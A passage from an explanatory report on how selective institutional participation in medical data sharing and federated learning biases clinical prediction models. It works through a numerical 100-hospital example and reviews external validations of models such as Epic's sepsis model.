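Institutions also have to consider how their patients would react. In a survey in *Health data sharing in Germany*, about 43 percent of respondents were willing to share their health data with public research institutions, and 29 percent with private ones. Sixty-six percent were unwilling to share it with technology companies. A hospital that cares about its reputation may therefore agree to a university's request and turn down the same request from a software company.

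Some institutions decline or never answer because they lack staff. Interviewees in Thailand, most of them academics and technology developers, cited a lack of staff time and limited incentives to share data outside the organization, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for Data Sharing Related to Artificial Intelligence Tools*. Institutions often stay out even though they are willing to share. In a survey of emergency-care leaders in the United Kingdom and Ireland, *Perceptions and knowledge of machine learning for paediatric related decision support*, 92.3 percent saw value in making data available for research, but 27.7 percent either said that none of theirs would be accessible or did not know. A refusal can also come from a single department. One of Kuo and colleagues' interviewees had agreement from hospitals, but their computer departments would not give the project the access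 it needed.

These studies identify reasons for joining or staying out, but they don't show how often each one determines an institution's decision. Only four of the 21 people Kuo and colleagues interviewed worked for organizations that hold the data, and all 21 were already familiar with federated learning, so the study did not include institutions that had never considered it.

### Indigenous control of data

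For Indigenous peoples, consent can also rest with the community. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence in digital health for Indigenous populations* defines Indigenous data sovereignty as the right of Indigenous peoples to own, control, access and possess data about their members, knowledge, customs and territories. Because this right is collective, a community may object to a use of its records even if the clinic and the individual patient would accept it. *Rectifying Genocidal Data Stewardship* includes electronic health records in the data that Tribal Nations in the United States have a sovereign right to control.

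Past exploitation of Indigenous data is one reason some Indigenous communities insist on controlling its use. *Development of a Blockchain-Based Platform to Enable Indigenous Data Sovereignty* argues that refusal is an expression of sovereignty, and that designers should respect it rather than treat it as a barrier to uptake. If that is right, developers should not try to overcome a community's refusal to contribute data, even though the model may work worse for that community as a result.

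In the United States, a recognized Tribe's authority over data generally ends at the borders of its land unless a statute or court ruling extends it, according to *Health technology design considerations specific to Indigenous Data Sovereignty and implementation science*. A city hospital may therefore be able to contribute the records of a Tribe's members without asking the Tribe.

Government agencies also withhold data from Tribes. *A systematic review of responsible stewardship of research and health data* reports that state and local agencies do not readily share their data with tribal health authorities, although Congress gave those authorities the same public health powers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, only 26 states could report death rates for American Indian and Alaska Native communities, partly because agencies had recorded people as "other" or multiracial. Similar misclassification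 may help explain why American Indian patients make up a smaller share of Cosmos than of the Census, and their low share is not evidence that any Tribe refused to contribute data.

### Chains of exits

Institutions can also leave after joining, and one departure may make others more likely. Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning*, compare federations to the market for used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad offer an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. The average car gets worse, the price falls, and more owners withdraw. In a federation, quality means how closely an institution's records match the population the model is for. If only the institution knows how good its data is, those with the best data may find that the others' records make the shared model worse than one they could train alone. When they leave, the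 average quality falls, and the institutions with the next best data have a reason to leave too.

In the version that Capitaine and colleagues analyse, the coordinator asks each institution to report its data quality and plans the training based on the answers. In the end, either no institution takes part or only the one with the worst data does. In the second case, selection bias is at its maximum because that institution's records are the least like the target population. If every institution's data quality were public, the best plan would include all of them and collect records only from those with the best data.

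*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies how participation changes from one round to the next. Each institution takes part only if its expected gain meets its own threshold, and that gain depends on how many others took part in the previous round. In an invented example, ten hospitals belong to a federation, and the model is worth one point to each member for every hospital that belongs. Their thresholds are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 points, so all ten are willing to stay. Then the hospital with the lowest threshold withdraws over a legal dispute. The model is now worth 9 points, so the hospital with a threshold of 10 leaves. That lowers the value to 8, so the hospital with a threshold of 9 leaves, and the process continues until no members remain.

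Now suppose each departure lowers the model's value by only half a point. After the first hospital withdraws, the model is worth 9.5 points, and the hospital with a burden of 10 leaves. The value falls to 9, the hospital with a burden of 9 breaks even, and all eight remaining hospitals stay. Kim and colleagues prove the general condition: if any change in participation causes a smaller change in the next round, participation settles at a single level and no chain can start. They tested their framework in simulations and on clothing pictures, not in a working federation of hospitals.

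Which institutions leave first depends on their alternatives to taking part. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026), a theoretical paper about financial institutions, finds that those with high-quality data can have good enough alternatives to opt out, and that their departure can lead others to leave. The same institutions may also form either a small coalition or a large one, so two federations with identical potential members could end up with very different training data.

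*FedShard* (2025) considers a member that withdraws and has its influence removed from the model, a process called unlearning. Another member will follow if the damage to the model plus the burden of unlearning exceeds what it would lose by leaving. If a hospital would lose the equivalent of 5 points of accuracy by leaving, and its burden from unlearning is equivalent to 1 point, it will leave once the shared model has lost more than 4 points. Some of Kuo and colleagues' interviewees wanted guarantees that members could withdraw in this way, to persuade more organizations to join. These guarantees would also make it easier for a chain of exits to start.

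If a hospital could still use the shared model after leaving, it would lose less by leaving if its patients resembled other members' patients than if they were unusual. In experiments with everyday images, *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2025) found that the shared model worked better for a participant that had dropped out when more of the others held similar data.

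Real federations are harder to leave than the ones in these theories. Everyone Kuo and colleagues interviewed described projects that ran under legal contracts, which set penalties for violations. Membership can also fall sharply for ordinary reasons, such as the change of software that took English practices out of the GOLD database.

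## How does selective contribution distort a model?

Training minimizes the model's average error on the contributing institutions' records, and that average leaves out everyone else's patients. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, distinguished two quantities. Let s be 1 for a record in the training data and 0 for any other record in the target population. The developer wants to minimize E[error], the expected error over the whole target population, but training minimizes E[error | s = 1], the expected error over the training records.

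If the contributors' records are a random sample of the target population, the same model minimizes error on both. Otherwise, training can work as intended and still produce a model that serves the target population worse than another model would have. Researchers call this an objective mismatch.

### An example with 100 hospitals

Suppose 100 hospitals of equal size, 30 academic and 70 community, want a model that predicts serious complications after surgery. For patients with one particular combination of recorded age, diagnoses and test results, the true risk is 10 percent at the academic hospitals and 20 percent at the community hospitals, perhaps because the community hospitals have fewer nurses at night. The records don't include staffing levels or hospital type. Ninety percent of the academic hospitals and 20 percent of the community hospitals contribute data, so the model is trained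 on data from 27 academic and 14 community hospitals.

Since the model can't tell the hospitals apart, it has to give all these patients the same predicted risk, p. Measured in percentage points, the part of the contributors' squared error that depends on p is proportional to:

27 × (p − 10)² + 14 × (p − 20)²

(The choice of p doesn't affect the rest, which comes from chance because each patient either has a complication or doesn't.) The sum is smallest where 27 × (p − 10) + 14 × (p − 20) = 0, so p = 550/41 = 13.4 percent. With all 100 hospitals, the sum would be 30 × (p − 10)² + 70 × (p − 20)², which is smallest at the true average of 17 percent.

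| Hospitals | Number | True risk | Predicted risk | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 30 | 10% | 13.4% | +3.4 |
| Community | 70 | 20% | 13.4% | −6.6 |
| Contributors | 41 | 13.4% | 13.4% | 0 |
| Non-contributors | 59 | 19.5% | 13.4% | −6.1 |
| All | 100 | 17% | 13.4% | −3.6 |

If doctors give extra monitoring to everyone with a predicted risk above 15 percent, no patient with this profile gets it, although all of those at the community hospitals should. The model underestimates risk as much at the 14 community hospitals that contributed as at the 56 that didn't, because the 27 academic contributors outnumber the 14. A developer who tested the model on new patients from the 41 contributors would find it perfectly calibrated, with the predicted risk and the observed rate both at 13.4 percent.

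Selective contribution causes only part of the error. A model trained on all 100 hospitals would predict 17 percent for everyone and still underestimate the risk at community hospitals by 3 points, because the records don't include hospital type. Selective contribution raises that error from 3 points to 6.6.

Assuming equal sizes also makes the model look more accurate than it would be. Contributors tend to be large, and developers usually weight each record equally, so larger hospitals have more influence on the model. If each academic hospital had three times as many of these patients as a community hospital, the model would predict 11.5 percent and underestimate the community risk by 8.5 percentage points.

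### Enrolling and taking part

In federated learning, an institution can miss out on training in two ways. It may never join, or it may join and then miss some of the rounds. Morishita (2026), in *Who Trains Matters*, combines them in one formula for each client, meaning each phone or institution that could train the model:

inclusion probability in a round = probability of enrolling × probability of taking part in that round, once enrolled

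Morishita is describing phones, where the software version or the owner's consent can decide whether a phone is enrolled, and its battery and network connection affect whether it takes part in a given round. For a hospital, enrolment depends on eligibility, technical ability and agreement, while a server failure or an overworked IT department might keep an enrolled hospital out of a round.

According to Morishita, most earlier work deals with enrolled clients that miss rounds, and much less with clients that never enrol. Suppose that, among the 100 hospitals, enrolled academic hospitals take part in 95 percent of rounds and enrolled community hospitals in 50 percent. The inclusion probabilities are then 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86 for an academic hospital and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for a community hospital, and plain averaging would give a prediction of about 12.1 percent. Correcting for the missed rounds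 only brings the prediction back to 13.4 percent, because 56 community hospitals never enrolled. Reaching 17 percent would mean counting each contributing community hospital five times, and the coordinator can work out that number only if it knows how many community hospitals did not enrol.

### Three ways for data to be missing

How much missing data harms a model depends on why the data are missing. Statisticians distinguish three types of missing data, and Zadrozny matched them to the ways training records can be selected.

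Data are missing completely at random when their absence is unrelated to the patients or the institutions. Suppose the coordinator can afford only 41 hospitals, picks them at random from the list of 100, and all 41 accept. On average, the sample contains 12.3 academic and 28.7 community hospitals, the same proportions as in the target population. The prediction will differ from 17 percent only by chance, and the difference will usually be smaller with a larger sample.

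Data are, confusingly, called missing at random when their absence depends only on things the records contain. Suppose community hospitals join less often, but every record gives the type of hospital, and the community hospitals that join have the same risks as those that don't. A model that uses the hospital type can then learn a risk of 10 percent for academic hospitals and 20 percent for community hospitals. Its estimate for community hospitals is less precise because it has only 14 of them to learn from, but the estimate isn't biased.

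Data are missing not at random when their absence depends on something the records lack, which can include the outcome itself. A community hospital with many complications might decline to share data because its managers fear being compared with other hospitals. Suppose the 14 community hospitals that contribute have a true complication risk of 15 percent and the 56 that decline have a risk of 21.25 percent, so the average is still 20 percent. Even if every record includes the hospital type, the model now predicts 15 percent for all community hospitals and underestimates the risk at the non-contributors by 6.25 percentage points.

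Zadrozny also lists a case in which selection depends only on the outcome, as when hospitals send a registry all their deaths but only some of their survivors. This makes deaths look more common than they are, and methods exist to correct for this bias.

*FLOSS* (Goetze, Felten and colleagues, 2025) argues that federated data are likely to be missing not at random. It studies people who can opt out of training on their own devices, and who may do so because their data are sensitive or because the model works badly for them. Hospitals could do the same, since one that gets little from a shared model has a reason to leave.

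The developer can't tell from the contributors' records which type applies. In both of the last two examples, the developer receives records from 14 community hospitals, and those records don't show the risk at the other 56.

### Why more contributors may not help

Goetze and colleagues proved that, when data are systematically missing, training only on the clients that respond doesn't approach the best model for all clients, however many respond. As more respond, their average error approaches E[error | s = 1], which generally differs from E[error]. If the example had 1,000 hospitals instead of 100 and the same proportions joined, 270 academic and 140 community hospitals would contribute, and the model would still predict 13.4 percent. In Goetze and colleagues' simulations of a simple yes-or-no prediction task, adding clients did not improve accuracy unless the training accounted for the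 opt-outs.

The prediction depends on which institutions the developer adds. Recruiting the three remaining academic hospitals would make it slightly worse, at 13.2 percent. Recruiting 14 more community hospitals would raise it to 15.1 percent.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of an average calculated from part of a population:

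error = ρ × σ × √((1 − f)/f)

Here f is the share of the population in the data, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, and ρ is the correlation between the outcome and being in the data. The formula only rearranges the definition of the error, so it holds however the data are selected, as long as the records are accurate.

In the example, f is 0.41, so the last term is √(0.59/0.41) = 1.20. The standard deviation of the risk across the 100 hospitals is 10 × √(0.3 × 0.7) = 4.58 points. The error is −3.59 points, so ρ = −3.59/(4.58 × 1.20) = −0.65. This is a strong negative correlation, meaning that hospitals with higher risks were less likely to join.

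The correlation looks negligible when we count patients instead of hospitals. Each patient either has a complication or doesn't, so outcomes vary much more, with a standard deviation of √(0.17 × 0.83), or 37.6 points. The error is still −3.59 points, but ρ is only −0.08.

Meng's main point is that correlations this small can ruin a very large dataset. He measures the damage by the size of the random sample that would have the same typical error, which is roughly f/(1 − f) divided by ρ², or about 110 patients in the example. If every hospital has 1,000 patients with the profile, the 41 contributors supply 41,000 records, but these estimate the average risk no better than about 110 patients drawn at random from all 100 hospitals. Ten times as many records from the same hospitals would not improve the estimate.

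More records would, however, make the developer more confident. The usual 95 percent confidence interval from 41,000 records runs from about 13.1 to 13.7 percent, which excludes the true figure of 17 percent. More records would narrow the interval further around the wrong number. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." His example is the 2016 American presidential election. Using a large survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1 percent of eligible voters, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

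Increasing coverage from 50 to 80 percent of a population only halves the error if ρ and σ stay fixed. The correlation also depends on the outcome. A set of hospitals might be badly unrepresentative for surgical complications but good for predicting who will need a hearing test, so no single figure can describe how representative a dataset is.

Developers need some information about the non-contributors to calculate ρ, because every record in the contributors' data has the same value for being included. The formula concerns averages, and it fits the example because the model gives everyone with the profile the same prediction. If a model's predictions vary from patient to patient, the formula applies to each group of similar patients separately.

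### The bias floor

Longer training doesn't remove the error either. Morishita worked out how far a federated model remains from the best one for the target population after a given number of rounds. Part of the distance comes from the model's starting point and part from random noise, and both shrink as the rounds continue. The remainder, which Morishita calls the bias floor, stays the same. It is proportional to:

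ε² × G²/μ

The residual weighting error, ε, is the largest proportion by which any client's weight in the average differs from its correct weight. G² measures how strongly the clients' data pull the model in different directions, and μ measures how steeply the model's error rises as the model moves away from its best setting.

Morishita's proof uses two clients, and a version with two hospitals shows why the quantities are squared. A model trained only on hospital A's data would predict 10 percent, and one trained only on hospital B's would predict 20 percent. The hospitals count equally in the target population, so the best shared prediction is 15 percent. If selection gives A a weight of 1.5 and B a weight of 0.5, then ε is 0.5 and the model predicts 12.5 percent. It misses by 2.5 points, which adds 6.25 to the average squared error. With weights of 1.25 and 0.75, ε is halved, the model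 misses by 1.25 points, and the added error falls to 1.56, a quarter as much. If the hospitals differ twice as much, at 5 and 25 percent, the original weights give a prediction of 10 percent and an added error of 25, four times the original 6.25.

A federation can therefore tolerate badly wrong weights if its hospitals are very similar, but not if they are very different. Even a partial correction helps a lot, because halving the weighting error removes three-quarters of the floor.

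Morishita's formula assumes that the error has a single lowest point, like the bottom of a bowl, which is not generally true of neural networks. It also applies only to weighting errors of at most 50 percent, and in the 100-hospital example academic hospitals have more than twice their correct weight. Morishita tested the idea on simulated clients, using logistic regression. Plain averaging settled well above the lowest possible error. Correcting only for missed rounds reduced the error but left a gap, which widened as enrolment became more selective.

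### When selection does little harm

Selective contribution can have almost no effect on a model if selection depends only on recorded features, every kind of institution contributes data, and the model is flexible enough to learn the true relationship between the features and the outcome.

If selection depends only on recorded features, patients with the same recorded features have the same risk whether or not their hospital contributed. Zadrozny illustrated this by fitting a logistic regression to 1,000 invented data points. When she removed most of the points at one end of the range, the fitted curve hardly changed, because the few that remained there still lay along it. She then used the public Adult dataset and made people under 30 nine times as likely to be selected as older people. For logistic regression, the disadvantage of training on the skewed sample shrank as the sample grew.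 But naive Bayes, a simpler method that treats each feature as if it were unrelated to the others, made more errors as it was trained on more of the skewed data.

How much selective contribution distorts a model depends partly on which relationships the model can represent. Suppose the risk of a complication is flat until the age of 70 and then climbs steeply, and most of the contributors' patients are under 70. A straight line fitted to their data will be nearly flat and will underestimate the risk for older patients elsewhere. A model that can fit a curve will learn the climb from the few older patients in the data. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) similarly explains that, with enough data, ordinary training gives the best predictions if the model can represent the true relationship, while an over-constrained model may fit only some kinds of patients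 well.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, studied the case where contributors differ from the target population only in their mix of features and the model can represent the true relationship between features and outcomes. They proved that no method then beats ordinary training on the contributors' data by more than a constant factor. The error still depends on how much those data reveal about the kinds of patients who are common in the target population, so a developer with few such patients needs more records overall. When the model can't represent the true relationship, this guarantee no longer holds and reweighting can do better.

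Ge and colleagues suggest that today's large models nearly meet the condition because they are so flexible, but *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) notes that even flexible models can be unable to represent the true relationship. Flexibility also can't make up for a missing kind of institution. If no community hospital had joined, the model could have learned only the 10 percent risk at academic hospitals, even with a field for hospital type.

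Selection on recorded features can also seriously harm a model's performance. Chauhan and colleagues focused on this kind of selection in simulations with synthetic and semi-synthetic patients. Their models performed much worse on the target population than on the study population, and performance differed substantially between patients who resembled those selected and patients who resembled those left out.

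### When it does the most harm

Selective contribution distorts a model most when patients with similar records have different outcomes at contributing and non-contributing institutions. In that case, neither more records of the same kind nor a more flexible model helps, because the records don't contain the information that separates the two groups.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) deliberately created this situation by training a model on people in West Virginia without data on their education, then applying it in Maryland, where education levels are different. The relationship between the remaining features and the outcome was therefore different too, and the model did worse. The paper points out that recording an extra feature can cost less than collecting enough data from a new place. In the 100-hospital example, the equivalent is adding a field for hospital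 type.

Clinical records are prone to this kind of error. Lasko and Strobl (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, argue that developers should expect a model that works at one site to do worse at another, even after careful training. They trace the problem to the early days of medical AI, when researchers who compared three sites blamed differences in conditional probabilities, such as the chance of a disease given a symptom. The physician Alvan Feinstein rejected probabilistic diagnosis altogether, because the accuracy of observations, how common diseases were, and even the definitions of findings varied from place to place. The rural hospital's missing follow-up appointments are a difference of this kind, because they had a different meaning there than at the contributing hospitals.

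Outcomes can be selectively recorded as well. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) studies models whose developers know an outcome only if an earlier decision revealed it, as when a doctor orders the test that finds a disease. A developer may then face two layers of selection, because some hospitals contribute no records and the others have no diagnoses for patients who weren't tested. To estimate a model's error in a new population from such data, Ulichney and Coston have to assume that testing depends only on recorded features and that patients with the same features have the same outcomes in both populations. Developers can't check either assumption directly against the data, and they can only partly check whether enough patients of each kind have a known outcome.

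*Beyond Reweighting* (2024) compared randomized experiments at different sites and found that differences in recorded traits did not fully explain why the results differed. But the size of the recorded differences helped predict the size of the unexplained ones. A database whose patients match the census on age and sex may therefore deserve somewhat more trust than one whose patients don't, although a good match can't rule out a hidden difference.

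Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, examined what happens when developers know only some of the reasons for selection. They drew skewed samples from All of Us, an American research programme with more than 600,000 participants, using factors such as income and insurance, and hid some of those factors from the methods they were testing. Standard corrections, which adjust for the factors the developer can see, underestimated the model's error in the full population in 18 to 26 percent of cases. The authors' own method, which estimates the worst case, did so in 3 percent.

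They also trained models to predict high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes on MIMIC-IV, a set of patient records from a Boston teaching hospital, and tested them on All of Us. Their worst-case estimate came much closer to the actual drop in performance than the standard corrections did. All of Us consists of volunteers, so it does not perfectly represent the US population, and the drop could be larger among people who neither volunteer for research nor attend a teaching hospital.

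## How do medical models perform at institutions that gave no data?

Medical models often perform worse at hospitals that supplied no training data, but the drop varies widely, and some models do just as well. A model can also rank patients well by risk at a new hospital but predict the wrong level of risk. The best-known case of a model performing worse at new hospitals is a sepsis model that Epic, the company that runs Cosmos, built into its record software.

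### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic built the first version of its sepsis prediction model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. It used penalized logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from a patient's record, such as laboratory results and medications, and keeps the weights small so that the model doesn't fit quirks of its training data. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Most of them had therefore contributed no training data, though they had not necessarily refused to share their records.

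In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. The software recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes. The AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The study's totals imply the following results for alerts at a score of 6 or higher.

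| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67 percent of sepsis cases, even though it raised an alert in 18 percent of all hospitalizations. Only 12 percent of alerts were correct, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. The model also added little to what doctors already knew. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 (7 percent) whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

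Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study and said a higher alert threshold would reduce false alarms. A higher threshold would also make the model miss even more cases, and changing the threshold can't raise the AUC.

The two AUCs aren't directly comparable because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, while the Michigan team combined federal surveillance criteria with a rule that required codes to appear alongside signs of inflammation and organ failure. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The fall from Epic's figures to 0.63 therefore reflects a change in both definition and hospital.

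The definition of a disease can greatly affect a model's measured performance, even when the model is not moved to a new institution. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) evaluated a locally trained model within one health system in the northeastern United States. How well the model ranked patients, the share of its alerts that were correct and the warning time it gave all varied substantially with the definition of sepsis.

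### Other hospitals and a second version

Later tests of the first version, including one in two county emergency departments in Houston, also found that it performed poorly. The largest test covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals from 2020 to 2022. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less severely ill.

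Differences in case difficulty complicate any comparison of contributors with non-contributors. A sepsis model could have a higher AUC at a small hospital that gave no data than at a large contributor simply because the small hospital's cases are easier to spot. This could happen even though large centres supply a great deal of medical training data and models might be expected to work best there.

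Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can fine-tune it by adjusting its parameters on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Andrew Wong had also led the 2021 study.

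| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version beat the first at all four sites, where the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. It had its lowest AUCs in Michigan and Oregon, the two sites with the most sepsis, which fits the pattern in the nine-hospital study. Thresholds also varied so much that if Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, the model would have caught fewer than 60 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases.

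These AUCs leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Wong and colleagues excluded them because Epic advises against using first-hour scores without a blood count. These patients made up 10 percent of sepsis cases at Emory and 30 percent at Michigan. The alerts may also have made the model look more accurate than it was, because the study's definition of sepsis depends on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order them.

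More importantly, all four health systems had fine-tuned the model on their own records before using it. Wong and colleagues say that they can't tell how it performs without fine-tuning. Their results therefore show how well the model works after a hospital has supplied data to its own copy, but not how it would work at a small hospital with too few sepsis cases or staff to fine-tune it.

Most of the second version's alerts are still false. Tuttle and colleagues found that 14.5 percent of the patients the model flagged at a score of 25 had sepsis. When they counted each prediction separately, about 4 percent of alerts were correct. They suggest that the model may work better in emergency departments than over a whole hospital stay, citing a study of 35,076 emergency department visits in which the AUC was 0.90, higher than the AUC they measured.

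### Moving models between intensive care units

Shared databases of intensive care records make it easier to isolate the effect of changing hospitals, because researchers can define the outcome the same way at every hospital. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* (Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara, 2022) used records of 70,126 hospitalizations at 179 American hospitals. It examined how the performance of models that predict death changes when they are used outside the hospitals or regions where they were developed, a difference it calls the generalization gap.

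*From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023) transferred models between four databases: MIMIC from Boston, eICU from many American hospitals, HiRID from Bern and AUMCdb from Amsterdam. Models that predicted death had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.86 on new patients from the database they were trained on. AUCs fell on other databases, by as much as 0.210 for a model of acute kidney injury trained on the Amsterdam data and tested on eICU. Models trained on MIMIC or eICU transferred better, especially between those two, perhaps because both hold American records.

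Training on several databases reduced the drop in performance at new institutions. The resulting models often did as well in a new database as the best single-database model, with exceptions for kidney injury. Models whose training data included the test hospitals generally did as well as or better than models trained on one source. A hospital may therefore gain from contributing, but a model trained on varied hospitals can also serve a hospital that doesn't contribute fairly well.

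*Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (2018) found even less of a penalty when it trained models on some eICU hospitals and tested them on others. Performance varied greatly between hospitals but was not consistently worse at those left out of training. For a left-out hospital, a model built elsewhere and adjusted to fit local patients ranked them by risk more accurately than a model trained only on local records, even when there were many local records. A hospital that contributes no data may therefore get worse predictions than contributors do, but better ones than it would get from its own model. The study predicted only death and used a small part of the available information, so the results might differ for sepsis.

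Every hospital in these databases was able and willing to share its records, including the hospitals that researchers hold out for testing. The held-out hospitals stand in for non-contributors, so if hospitals that never share differ from them in important ways, the generalization gap will understate the participation gap.

### When ranking holds and calibration fails

A model can rank patients equally well at a new hospital but predict the wrong risks. Suppose the records of patients who die look alike at two hospitals, and so do the records of patients who survive, but the odds of dying are twice as high at the second hospital. A model trained at the first hospital will have the same AUC at the second, because it distinguishes patients who die from those who survive equally well. But all its predictions will be too low. For a patient with a predicted risk of 10 percent, the odds of dying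 are 1 to 9 at the first hospital and 2 to 9 at the second, where the true risk is about 18 percent.

In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, pooling the databases improved the AUC but often worsened calibration, and the pooled models frequently overestimated risk in the new database. A developer checking only the AUC would have concluded that pooling had largely solved the problem, but doctors relying on the predicted risks would have treated too many patients.

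Even adapting a model to a new hospital may not fix its calibration. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (2026) found that locally adapted models ranked patients well but gave risks that were compressed and systematically shifted. Compressed risks are too close together, so patients with true risks of 2 and 40 percent might get predictions of 10 and 25 percent. Shifted risks are consistently too high or too low. The models ranked patients well partly because the study measured ranking in the last 48 hours of each stay, when it is usually clearer who is dying.

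A hospital can correct both faults without sharing any records by comparing the model's past predictions with what happened to its patients. But it needs enough cases of the outcome the model predicts, such as death, to estimate the correction.

### Errors by patient group

Overall performance can also hold steady while the errors shift between groups of patients. Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, trained a model to detect COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs in patients arriving at hospital. The training data came only from Oxford's hospitals and consisted of 114,957 visits from before the pandemic and 701 from patients who tested positive in the first wave. The team then tested the model on later patients at Oxford and on patients at three other hospital groups that had supplied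 no training data.

For each hospital group, the measure of disparity was the standard deviation, across ethnicities, of the share of COVID-19 cases that the model caught. A larger standard deviation means that the model's ability to catch the disease varied more with the patient's ethnicity.

| Hospital group | Patients | COVID-19 cases | AUC | Spread between ethnic groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
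| Oxford (later patients) | 22,857 | 2,012 | 0.87 | 3.9 |
| Portsmouth | 37,896 | 2,005 | 0.87 | 4.9 |
| Birmingham | 10,293 | 439 | 0.87 | 9.9 |
| Bedfordshire | 1,177 | 144 | 0.89 | 9.6 |

The model had no participation gap in AUC, but the spread between ethnic groups was about two and a half times as large at Birmingham and Bedfordshire as at Oxford. South Asian patients made up 2.4 percent of the pre-pandemic Oxford patients and 13.2 percent of those at Birmingham, so their under-representation in the training data might explain some of the difference.

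Chance might also explain some of it. Birmingham had 41 Chinese patients, and if they caught COVID-19 at the hospital's overall rate, only about two of them had it. One missed case would then lower that group's figure by 50 percentage points. Oxford's figures are steadier because it had more than four times as many cases.

Yang and colleagues also trained a second version to reduce the differences between ethnic groups. While the model learned to detect COVID-19, another network learned to predict each patient's ethnicity from the model's output, and the training penalized the model when those predictions were accurate. At Oxford, which supplied the training data, this cut the spread in the share of cases caught from 3.9 points to 2.2. At each of the other three hospital groups, the spread fell by only 0.1 points, although the differences in false alarms did narrow at Birmingham.

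### A review of models in use

*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, a 2026 review by Chen, Li and Lin, covered 171 studies, published up to January 2024, of models that regulators had approved or that hospitals were using. The review compared each model's accuracy, the share of cases it got right, with that of clinicians who judged the same cases.

| Where researchers tested the model | AI accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy |
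|---|---|---|
| Country or city where it was developed | 82.9% | 77.3% |
| Elsewhere | 74.1% | 76.3% |

AI was 8.8 points less accurate at institutions that gave no training data, while clinicians were only 1 point less accurate there. This makes it less likely that harder cases alone explain AI's drop. Clinicians were 2.2 points more accurate than AI at these institutions, but that difference could easily be chance (P = 0.45). The review therefore shows that AI was no longer more accurate than clinicians, but doesn't establish that it was less accurate.

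The table doesn't show a participation gap, though, because the review defined home by place rather than by who supplied data. A hospital near the developer counts as home even if it contributed nothing. The two rows also come from different studies of different models and diseases, so they don't compare the same model in two places. The rows don't seem to cover every study either, because clinicians' overall average of 77.8 percent is higher than their figure in either row.

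The review argues that a model that only matches clinicians could still help where specialists are scarce, but that overworked clinicians with poor equipment may be an easy standard to match. In lower-middle-income countries, AI scored 76.7 percent and clinicians 82.2 percent, which the review reports as no significant difference (P = 0.48). Only about eight of the studies came from those countries, too few to tell a real deficit of that size from chance.

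### What the tests of Cosmos models leave out

Epic trained its newest models on data from far more institutions than its first sepsis model, but it has not yet published a test of them at institutions outside the training data. Waxler and colleagues drew Comet's test patients from the health systems that supplied its training data. Epic has since released models called Curiosity, the first in February 2026 and a larger one in August. Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity-0826-4B*, also tested the larger model on patients from the health systems that supplied its training data, using 172 million patients for training and 19.1 million others for testing. Its AUC for predicting 30-day readmission in adults was 0.799, compared with 0.772 for its predecessor. Its AUCs for predicting death in several settings ranged from 0.82 to 0.94.

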